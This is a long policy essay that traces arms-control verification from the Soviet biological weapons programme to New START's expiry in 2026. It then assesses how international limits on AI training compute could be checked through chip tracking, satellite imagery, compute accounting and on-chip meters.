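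In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The dispute lasted until the early 1990s, when Russian and American researchers found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

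The programme's secrecy began to fail in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts, who already had his account, visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and far more production capacity than seemed necessary, but their hosts gave a peaceful explanation for everything. The visit raised strong suspicions, but an admission came only in 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued.

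Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept some random visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July. The American negotiator said it would not detect violations and would endanger both biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, and that December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

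The members never replaced the protocol. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs maintains a list of experts and laboratories for these investigations. But a secret factory could operate for years without triggering an investigation if no one used the weapons it made.

### Two ways in which technology gets in the way

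Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), try to explain why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Almost everything is dual-use to some degree, so they ask more specific questions, including how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which they call distinguishability. This depends on what the equipment looks like, where its owner puts it, how quickly it can change purpose, and whether military and civilian work follow the same path. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

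Their other question is how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors in a uranium plant learn mostly about uranium, but inspectors checking civilian drone factories for military work could learn about many other products and weapons. Greater integration therefore makes inspection riskier for the host.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that either problem is manageable alone. When military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish but integration is low, governments can accept intrusive inspections. When integration is high but a weapon is obvious, they can watch from outside or restrict what inspectors see. When uses are hard to distinguish and integration is high, the result is a "dead zone", where only close inspection would reveal cheating and hardly any government will allow it. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter,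 which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and places large AI computing clusters somewhere between fermenters and missile silos.

They scored 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods. Their scores for the cases most relevant here are below.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | High | Low | Low | Agreements with various means of checking |
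| Nuclear material | Low | Low | Low | Intrusive inspection |
| Chemicals | Low | Low | High | Intrusive inspection |
| Biology since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Agreement without verification |
| Space systems since 1970 | Low | High | High | No new agreement |

The space case is perhaps their best evidence, because Washington and Moscow failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons in the same years that they signed SALT II and the INF Treaty. They tried in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. However, Reagan also wanted to put missile defences in space, so he had another reason to find a ban unverifiable.

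### The theory against the three treaties

Nuclear safeguards fit the theory well. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since the Soviets would then have less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe use this case to show how the isolation of nuclear technology made inspection acceptable. Pressure from the superpowers also helped.

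Chemicals and modern biology have identical scores, yet thousands of inspections have been completed under the chemical weapons treaty and none under the biological one. Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals among the cases where inspection is possible, because armies used them for only a few purposes, and biology in the "dead zone," where it is not. But biological weapons were just as isolated within armed forces, so the scores cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only moderate support for their argument.

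Scoring the distinguishability of both chemical and biological technologies as "low" hides differences that a finer measure could show. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which require particular ingredients and leave recognisable traces. A biologist can start with a vial of germs and grow the rest, so an inventory means little, and neither an accounting balance nor a significant quantity would make much sense. Laboratories also keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines against them.

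Timing matters at least as much as a technology's integration into civilian industry. When governments left verification out of the biological treaty, genetic engineering had barely begun and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect, so Soviet secrecy and Western indifference explain that decision better than integration does. The chemical treaty took its final form after Gorbachev had agreed to foreign inspectors. Governments had large stockpiles they wanted to see destroyed, and chemical companies had helped to shape inspections they could accept.

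The theory explains more by 2001, because the American objections were largely about detection and disclosure. But ordinary politics still did much to harm the negotiations. The Bush administration disliked several multilateral treaties, drug companies opposed random visits, and the Pentagon was protecting biodefence projects. Iran and other developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken Western controls on exports of biological equipment, but Western governments refused to give up those controls.

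The technology did not make failure inevitable, since a different American president might well have accepted the draft, but it made the objections harder to answer. Supporters of the protocol could argue, probably correctly, that visits would deter some cheating and make a cover story harder to maintain. They could not promise that inspectors would recognise another Biopreparat, because experts had visited the original in 1991 and left without proof.

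## Accusations of cheating and the end of the treaties, 1983–2026

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called *After Detection—What?* Governments were putting most of their effort into detecting secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting how to respond if they found one. He argued that a government tempted to cheat would worry less about getting caught than about what the other side would do about it.

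Suppose a violator suffers only if the other side detects the violation and then responds. If detection is 90 per cent likely and a response then follows 20 per cent of the time, the violator has an 18 per cent chance of suffering for it. If detection is only 40 per cent likely but a response then follows 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 32 per cent.

Iklé saw several reasons why a democracy might not respond to a violation. The evidence may be ambiguous. The leaders who signed the treaty have an interest in believing that it works, and voters may not want to pay for new weapons. Even a government that does respond starts behind a violator who has been working in secret. Iklé was a senior Pentagon official in the summer of 1983, when American intelligence found a large radar in a part of Siberia where the ABM Treaty did not allow it.

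### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, but the one near Krasnoyarsk was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and its antenna faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. Satellite photographs left little doubt about either fact, so the two governments argued about the radar's purpose. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. American analysts answered that it looked almost identical to a known early-warning radar at Pechora, that it was poorly aimed for tracking satellites, and that it would close a gap in Soviet warning of missiles from the Pacific.

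The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn, and the Soviet representatives repeated that it was for space tracking. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later he dropped the "almost". The 1984 report also contained the mistaken accusation about Soviet test yields. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, called the record of Soviet violations clear. It was right about the radar, but people who heard both charges from the same government had no easy way to tell which was correct.

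Some Pentagon officials feared that the radar would help guide a nationwide missile defence. It was badly suited to that job because nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would have blinded a radar working at such low frequencies. So although the violation was clear, it had little military importance.

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building if the United States gave up its plans to modernise early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. It argued that new radars at these sites, which were outside American territory, would break the same article of the treaty. The United States replied that it was upgrading stations that had existed in 1972, and refused the trade. The Soviet complaint had some substance, since the new equipment was much more capable than the old.

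In September 1987 Gorbachev's government let three members of the US Congress walk through the unfinished radar buildings and take photographs. They came away doubting that the radar could run a missile defence, and judged it too incomplete to be a violation yet. The Reagan administration answered that the treaty forbade even starting to build it. Moscow halted construction the next month, but Washington wanted the radar demolished and said it would sign no START treaty until that happened.

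The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, was a violation. According to *The Big Five*, by Savel'yev and Detinov, lawful sites lay in the far north, where building on frozen ground would have been slow and expensive, so the leadership knowingly violated the treaty by choosing a cheaper one.

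American intelligence found the radar before it was operational, yet the Soviet government took six years to admit what it was. The evidence had hardly changed by then, but a new Soviet leadership wanted a START treaty that it could not have while the radar stood. This supports Iklé's point, although Washington was lucky to have something that Gorbachev wanted so much.

### Washington rereads the ABM Treaty

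While accusing Moscow of breaking the ABM Treaty, the Reagan administration adopted a less restrictive interpretation of it. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test missile defences based on new technologies such as lasers, even in space. Article V banned the development and testing of any space-based defence. But Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that another article described missile defences as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and concluded that the ban covered only those. Under an attached statement, the parties would discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles" if any were created, and Sofaer took this to mean that both sides were free to create them.

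Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected this "broad interpretation", though Nitze came to support it. They replied that the attached statement concerned only fixed, land-based systems, and that the components listed were only examples. Sofaer's reading would also have allowed the testing of most new technology under a treaty meant to last indefinitely. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that the administration was wrong. The treaty's text alone also supports Nunn's position better than the administration's.

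Within days of McFarlane's remark, Secretary of State Shultz announced that the administration would keep its programme within the older reading, but he insisted that the broad reading was legally correct. Congress later enforced the older reading through the defence budget, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The United States therefore never carried out the tests that the broad reading would have allowed. But Soviet officials could reasonably doubt the value of a limit that the other side's lawyers could reinterpret 13 years later.

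The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended without an accusation of cheating. It allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and states such as North Korea and Iran. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In March 2018 he unveiled a series of new nuclear weapons and presented them as Russia's response to the US withdrawal.

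### What the commissions could settle

Consultative commissions did best with questions about procedure. By 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles, and it was behind schedule on 41 of them. According to the Heritage Foundation, Soviet representatives admitted this in the Standing Consultative Commission before the Americans could complain. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines start sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both commitments.

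That case was easy to resolve because both governments agreed on the rule, satellites could see the launchers, and the remedy was minor. At Krasnoyarsk, Soviet representatives would have had to admit that their government had lied and demolish an enormous building, a decision that diplomats on a commission could not make.

### The 9M729

The INF Treaty's ban, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft. The treaty therefore let a party test a naval cruise missile from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher meant only for testing. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how Russia had exploited this exception. It first flew the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked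 lawful alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

The United States raised concerns about the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. It withheld the missile's name from the public until late 2017, probably to protect its sources. Russian officials first said they did not know which missile the Americans meant, then acknowledged the 9M729 but gave its range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 they displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away because a missile's range cannot be determined from its canister. Inspections might have helped, but the right to conduct them had expired in 2001.

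Russia also argued that the American missile-defence site in Romania used a banned launcher, because the launcher was derived from one that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the site lacked the equipment to fire them. An inspection could have tested this reply more easily than Russia's answer to the American accusations, because the site was fixed in place.

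Sokov counts the neglect of the treaty's Special Verification Commission among the reasons for its collapse. The governments had created the commission to handle such disputes but relied mostly on occasional meetings and public statements. The commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. Sokov adds that nobody can say whether using it more would have saved the treaty. Regular sessions might have produced a deal for each side to show the other its disputed equipment. But if the American account is right, Russia had planned the deception for years and wanted to keep the missile. By 2018 the Trump administration also wanted to be free to build such missiles, partly because China had many and had never joined the treaty.

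NATO's members backed the accusation in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Stronger evidence about the Russian missile came only during the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Reuters reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

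The United States had responded to a violation, as Iklé wanted, but its withdrawal from the treaty freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. The threat of withdrawal can deter a government from cheating only if that government wants to keep the treaty.

### How New START ended

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but never resumed the inspections. In August 2022 Russia formally withdrew its bases from inspection, claiming that Western travel restrictions would keep its inspectors out of the United States. It then postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in violation for refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

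Putin suspended Russia's participation that February but promised to stay within the numerical limits. He complained that the Americans wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and still "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities" (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). The United States then stopped sending Russia most of the treaty's data and notifications.

Russia also had an older technical complaint. To meet the treaty's limits, the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, or 56 in all, and Russia said it could not confirm that the change was permanent. Lewis and Stein (2026), two American arms-control specialists, give this complaint some support in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, where Lewis's impression was that the Navy could reverse the work fairly easily.

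In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer would have preserved the limits without the inspections or data exchanges. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

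Lewis and Stein discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had agreed informally to stay within the limits for six months. Lewis doubted that this would constrain either government, because without agreed definitions each could decide for itself which weapons counted. He thought Putin already called one new missile, the Oreshnik, intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suited him. An informal promise might still have given the two governments time for talks, but they were not holding any.

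### China and the Shenzhen declaration

The United States argues that China should be included in arms control because its nuclear forces are growing rapidly. Trump claimed in an interview that China could match the American arsenal within five years, as Kommersant's *Трамп* reports. China has long replied that the two largest nuclear powers should make deep cuts first. Equal limits would either allow China a large build-up or require the United States and Russia to cut far below their present forces, and Washington finds neither outcome attractive.

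A limit on launchers might be easier. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European foreign-policy institute ECFR, cites Lewis's estimate that China would probably stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it had. China could then accept the limit without giving anything up, but the limit would restrain it very little.

In the same interview Trump said that the United States was already negotiating with Russia and China. On 20 October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no bilateral dialogue. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) also reports that Putin had said on 1 October that he was ready for talks, but that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals.

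Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first, though this omission is only slight evidence of a softening. On 20 November, Ryabkov said that he understood China's position to be unchanged and saw no grounds to expect formal talks, whether between two countries or three, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks had yet been planned, according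 to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026).

The promised dialogue could still produce a modest agreement. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests one in which the United States, Russia and China would notify one another of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two countries, and China voluntarily warned the United States before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

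### Counting the decline

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden maintain a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students analysed it in a two-day research sprint, and several teams published short write-ups. Their figures are best treated as preliminary because the teams had so little time.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, count 99 verified compliance mechanisms, such as inspection rights, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors nearly always do the checking. In treaties among many states, an international body supplies the inspectors in almost half the cases. The team also reports finding promises not to interfere with national technical means only in bilateral treaties. But the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which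 had 22 signatories, contains such a promise, so the data or the coding must have missed it.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements going back to 1817 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. New agreements with independent verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s and fell to none in the 2000s. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no inspections, fits that count. But the count covers only new agreements, and inspectors continued to visit nuclear and chemical plants under the old ones.

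The team concludes that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. A count by decade can't establish that, and Sokov's argument that distrust is the reason for verification fits the INF talks at least as well. The 1990s were also unusual in many other ways, including the collapse of the Soviet Union.

A third paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The scores reflect factors such as the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors have, using weights the team chose.

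| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 54 | Ended 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 49 | United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |

The exact scores deserve little weight, because the Antarctic Treaty, which lets its main parties inspect any station at any time, ranks below a convention with no inspectors. But the four highest-scoring agreements have all expired or lost at least one essential party, while two with low scores survive. Intensive verification did not cause these agreements to end. Governments demanded it for the weapons they cared about most, and they were also most likely to abandon limits on those weapons when relations soured.

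### Inspection without inspectors

Igor Morić, of Princeton University, and Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published their proposal three months before New START expired. They accepted that Russia would not readmit inspectors soon and asked how much satellites could verify if each side made its forces easier for the other to observe from space. They call such measures "cooperative technical means".

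Under their plan, the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and set up a commission for disputes. To check compliance, one country would choose a missile silo and a time, and the other would open the silo door as a satellite passed overhead. Submarine crews would do the same with their missile hatches in port. Covers could hide equipment that the agreement did not limit. Mobile launchers and bombers could carry markings large enough to identify from space.

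Satellites are good at finding new silos. Digging one for the American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 private analysts using commercial images found hundreds of silos under construction in China. Radar satellites can also watch bases at night and through cloud. A government can publish commercial images without revealing what its spy satellites can see. Such images would have been useful in the dispute over the 9M729, although they would not have shown the missile's range.

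Counting warheads is much harder. The parties could assign each type of missile a fixed number, as START I did, but someone would still have to check that the missile carried no more. Morić and Korda suggest that crews could expose the front of a missile to a satellite. The image would show the maximum number of warheads the missile could be carrying, though it could not distinguish real ones from decoys. Commercial satellite images may not even show whether a launcher is loaded. In one image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell missile canisters from protective seals. Military satellites capture about three times as much detail.

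Morić and Korda are encouraged by an American assessment from January 2025. Nearly two years after Russia's suspension, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But in the same assessment, the department said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. American analysts were also drawing on what inspectors had learned before 2020, which becomes more outdated each year.

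Lewis raised the most serious doubt, which concerns submarines. He expected the United States to send them to sea with more warheads after New START expired, and thought the Russians would not know. One extra warhead on each of 20 missiles, on each of 12 submarines, would add 240 warheads that a satellite could not see through closed hatches. Cheating this way would be riskier if crews had to open a few hatches in port and uncover the warheads, with no time to remove any first. Morić and Korda concede that their system would at first be less likely than inspections to catch cheating. They propose it as an interim arrangement, and it looks worthwhile compared with no agreed checking at all, if Moscow and Washington would agree to it.

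## What could be counted and inspected in AI

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model responds. Weights, code and training data are easy to copy and hard to detect. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, so most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with them.

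### The nuclear comparison

In 2023 Baker asked whether nuclear arms control negotiators had overcome obstacles as serious as each of those that AI verification seemed likely to meet. Governments might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. By his rough calculations, inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, what states already spend on nuclear safeguards. He also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, and that each had come after a weaker one.

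His conclusion was hopeful, but it depended on researchers first developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments having a limited early system that they could expand quickly.

The main tools of nuclear verification all have rough counterparts in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists dozens of methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. It assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

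| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher counts | Inventory of chips by owner and location | Methods exist, but no international registry |
| Satellite images of silos | Images of data centres and their power and cooling equipment | In use by private researchers; unreliable for small sites |
| Factory-gate monitoring | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Methods exist, but no international system |
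| Telemetry | Records of what the chips are doing | Billing records exist; robust independent checks do not |
| Neutron counts on closed canisters | Devices that reveal only whether a rule was kept | Limited pilots; versions secure against a state are only proposals |

### How many chips a limit covers

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Take a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that it averages 40 per cent of that speed because it often has to wait for data:

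10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. A limit on operations therefore also limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, and inspectors can try to account for both.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An inventory that missed one chip in 2,000 would overlook about ten thousand, which could be enough for a forbidden run.

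### Counting chips

Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't count chips that way. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, governments declare their data centres and the chips inside. Inspectors count the chips and check the identity of a random sample, and security cameras then record any removals. Scher and Thiergart judged that a registry and inspections could start within a year if governments were willing. Chips are separate items, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so inspectors would avoid the measurement errors that occur at plutonium plants.

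Chips that companies sold before any registry existed are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Governments could trace more than outside researchers, since they can demand sales and customs records. But 300,000 missing chips would still be enough for 30 forbidden runs of 290 days each.

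New chips are much easier to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. TSMC produces nearly all of the processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. For the data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest gate monitoring of the kind used under START. They think it could be ready in less than two years.

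The plants at Votkinsk and Magna were on the treaty parties' own territory, but TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on factories that neither government runs.

Timing a chip's replies might also help to prove where it is. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could answer from somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years to develop, and they doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough against a determined government.

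### Buildings and power

A large data centre is relatively easy to find by satellite because it takes many months to build, needs a substantial power supply, and has rows of cooling equipment that distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to identify facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so a government agency could probably find many more.

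Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips need. Below that, a data centre becomes harder to distinguish from other industrial buildings. The forbidden run in the example, spread over 290 days, would therefore be right at the detection limit.

Images also show little about what the chips inside are doing. Power meters help somewhat because training tends to use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, but weather models and other scientific computing do too. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify such work as training. Without that figure, a government cannot sensibly decide how strong its suspicion should be before it makes an accusation.

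### Records of use

The nearest equivalent in AI to a missile's telemetry is a record of which chips ran what, for whom and for how long. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already keep such records for billing, and Ansari rates them as usable now. But unlike a missile's signals, which anyone with a suitable antenna could receive directly, a billing record comes from the company under suspicion. That makes it a kind of declaration, which inspectors would need ways to check.

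Software can sort computing jobs by their use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari cites a system that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training runs were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six will be genuine. The researchers also tested the system on operators who were not trying to fool it.

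Compute accounting resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant. The operator lists every job, and inspectors confirm a sample and add up the chip-hours. If confirmed jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours available, too few remain for a forbidden run. The margin of error determines how much work could be hidden. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which would need about 580 days to complete 10²⁶ operations.

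Inspectors could confirm a training job by repeating parts of it, as the researcher Yonadav Shavit and others have proposed. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result closely matches the later one. If 300 randomly chosen segments all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the segments are false. The main obstacle is finding a data centre that both governments trust with some of their most valuable secrets. Researchers have also found ways to fake the saved copies, so inspectors would need further tests.

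Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting what the chips can do. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while answering users' questions in text requires much less traffic. Operators could therefore divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the wiring and leave cameras to watch it, without seeing any code. SALT II similarly relied on visible physical differences when it exempted altered aircraft. The method is still a proposal, although existing equipment would probably be enough. The slow connections would interfere with lawful services that handle images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat the restriction.

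### Devices that give a narrow answer

AI developers would want inspections to protect their secrets, as neutron counts under the INF Treaty protected warhead designs, because a stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Several proposals therefore use a device that examines secret data but releases only a short answer, such as whether a run stayed below the limit.

One version uses confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips. Both sides agree on a program, each supplies encrypted data, and the chip runs the program without revealing either side's data to the other. This exists in limited form, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The participants were on friendly terms, so the pilot did not test whether the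 feature could withstand a hostile government.

Another version would put a meter on the chip to count its operations. One design would need about 400 million transistors, half of one per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, so it would take up little space. Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest a quicker route, which is to seal a small secure processor in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip. They guess that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

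Both sides have to believe that such a device does only what they agreed. A neutron detector is simple enough for the host's technicians to take apart and understand, but a processor is too complex for that, and either government might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it. The usual suggestions are to keep the design as simple as possible, publish it, use the same one in both countries, and let each side dismantle a random sample. These are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they would satisfy two rival intelligence services.

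### Six layers

No verification method is reliable alone, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six. The paper calls them "layers" because a cheater would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of the code and data it used | Limited versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
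| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Proposal; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power, heat and electromagnetic signals to estimate how much work the chips did | Simple meters exist; the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Could start soon |
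| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Exists |

Each technical layer has a serious drawback. Flaws in a chip's built-in security often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Arms-control negotiators had a similar dispute over telemetry, but AI companies have a better justification for encryption, which protects their weights from thieves. Sensors can be fitted to existing chips, but they measure work only approximately.

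The last three layers rely on people. Published lists credit 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a government could pick a small, loyal team, and AI systems may soon do much of the work.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic for whistleblowing, interviews and spying. A team small and loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers will probably also reveal little in interviews and be hard for spies to recruit. Taps and sensors can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about, so to find hidden ones the proposal relies mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward and on people talking.

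A cheater can choose where to cheat. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheater will use a hidden site, and the system will have at most a 20 per cent chance of catching the run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on declared sites.

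### When the same model needs fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the treaty was signed could be matched two years later with a ninth as many.

| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 290-day run | Days needed on 10,000 chips |
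|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 290 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 96 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 32 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 | 11 |

The threefold figure is roughly the standard estimate, but it is very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, equivalent to the computation falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years, a 290-day run could therefore need between about 360 and 3,000 chips.

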